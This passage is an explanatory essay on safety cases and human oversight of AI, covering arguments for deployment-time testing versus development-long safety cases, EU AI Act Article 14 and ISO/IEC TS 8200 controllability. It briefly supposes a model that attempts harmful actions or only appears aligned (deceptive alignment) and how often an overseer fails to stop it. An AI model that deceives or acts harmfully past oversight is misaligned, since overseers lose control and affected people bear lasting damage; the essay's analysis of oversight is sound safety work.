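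Comparative arguments are useful when nobody knows the right answer to measure against. For example, a government might argue that an AI system for assessing tenders is no worse than the existing process. But a comparative argument changes the top claim. The office model could be "no more harmful than a human assistant" even if neither could be stopped in time.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of the work on advanced models for addressing safety too late, by trying to justify a finished system at deployment on the grounds that tests found no dangerous behaviour. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and not merely because they survive tests. They argue that a safety case should accompany a system from design to retirement and record how each hazard became less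 likely or less severe. They also object to details, such as a published template that links evidence directly to a claim about cyberattacks, with no argument in between. CAE requires that argument so that readers can see why the evidence is enough.

Their alternative starts from the goal that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, splits this goal by hazardous event, and then argues from controls during development, deployment and later use. They work through two events, help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims). These are examples, and a real argument would need to claim that its list of events is complete, which would be at least as hard to support as the coverage claims in the illustration.

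A defender of the earlier work could reply that Clymer and colleagues chose to address deployment decisions and said that their framework could be adapted to training decisions, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. Lee and colleagues give a more fundamental reason for relying on tests of the finished model. Engineers specify an aircraft part before they build it, but developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, so a record of careful decisions cannot replace tests for properties that nobody could predict. An outside supplier may also change the model without notice.

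The two kinds of evidence support estimates of different quantities, so an argument can use both. Suppose a model attempts a harmful action in one task in 10,000, and the overseer fails to stop one attempt in ten. Lasting damage then occurs in one task in 100,000. If better training makes attempts ten times rarer, the rate falls to one in a million, provided the remaining attempts are no harder to catch. The illustration omitted how often the model attempts harm, and the criticism from York is right on this point, because a claim about stopping harm is much easier to support when attempts are rare.

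### Article 14 as a goal

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in recruitment, education and access to essential services. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put their name on them, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Much of it corresponds to the two gap conditions:

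| What the overseer must be able to do | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| Monitor the system's operation, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly | Monitorability |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Controllability |
| Interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state | Controllability |

The duty does not yet apply. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, which would otherwise have applied from that August. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

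No single agent could realise the outcome that the Article aims at. A chain for stopping a system would be

Anomaly ⇒ ◊ AnomalyShown

AnomalyShown ⇒ ◊ StopPressed

StopPressed ⇒ ◊ SafeState

The provider's software can show anomalies that it detects and can halt when somebody presses the button, but the middle link depends on a person to press it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to choose that person, who must have the necessary competence, training and authority under Article 26. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, threatens this link, and Article 14 requires providers to help overseers remain aware of it.

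The Article sets no time limits for these links, which is understandable in a law that covers both recruitment software and medical devices, but an assurance argument has to supply them. A log from normal operation would also be poor evidence for the last link. If nobody presses the button, the log satisfies StopPressed ⇒ ◊ SafeState even if the button is broken, so the provider has to test the button.

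If a firm used the office model to screen job applicants, the model would probably be a high-risk system. An overseer could reverse a rejection still in the queue. Once the letter had gone out, the overseer could send a correction, but the applicant might already have accepted another job. Stopping the model then would put it in a safe state but would not undo the harm.

### Controllability in ISO/IEC TS 8200

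ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, defines controllability as a property of an AI system that allows a person or another external agent to intervene in its functioning. Its framework covers whether an observer can determine the system's state, how the system moves between states, how control passes from one party to another, and ways to test all of these.

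The ISO notion of controllability is closer to Article 14 than to Letier and van Lamsweerde's definition, which concerns one agent and one goal. If the overseer can always see what the office model is doing and end its session, the model may well be controllable in the ISO sense. The overseer still lacks controllability for the claim about lasting damage, because that claim constrains outside systems. The ISO notion also includes some of what the formal model treats separately as monitorability, since nobody can sensibly take over a system without knowing its state.

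The specification also accounts for the time and risk involved in handing over control, which the "stop" link omits. If a person takes over while the office model is halfway through changing a customer's records, they have to find out which changes it has made and which remain. If that takes ten minutes, the sum of delays should include them. Ending the session at once might leave the records half changed, so the safest response could be to let the model finish one harmless step before stopping it.
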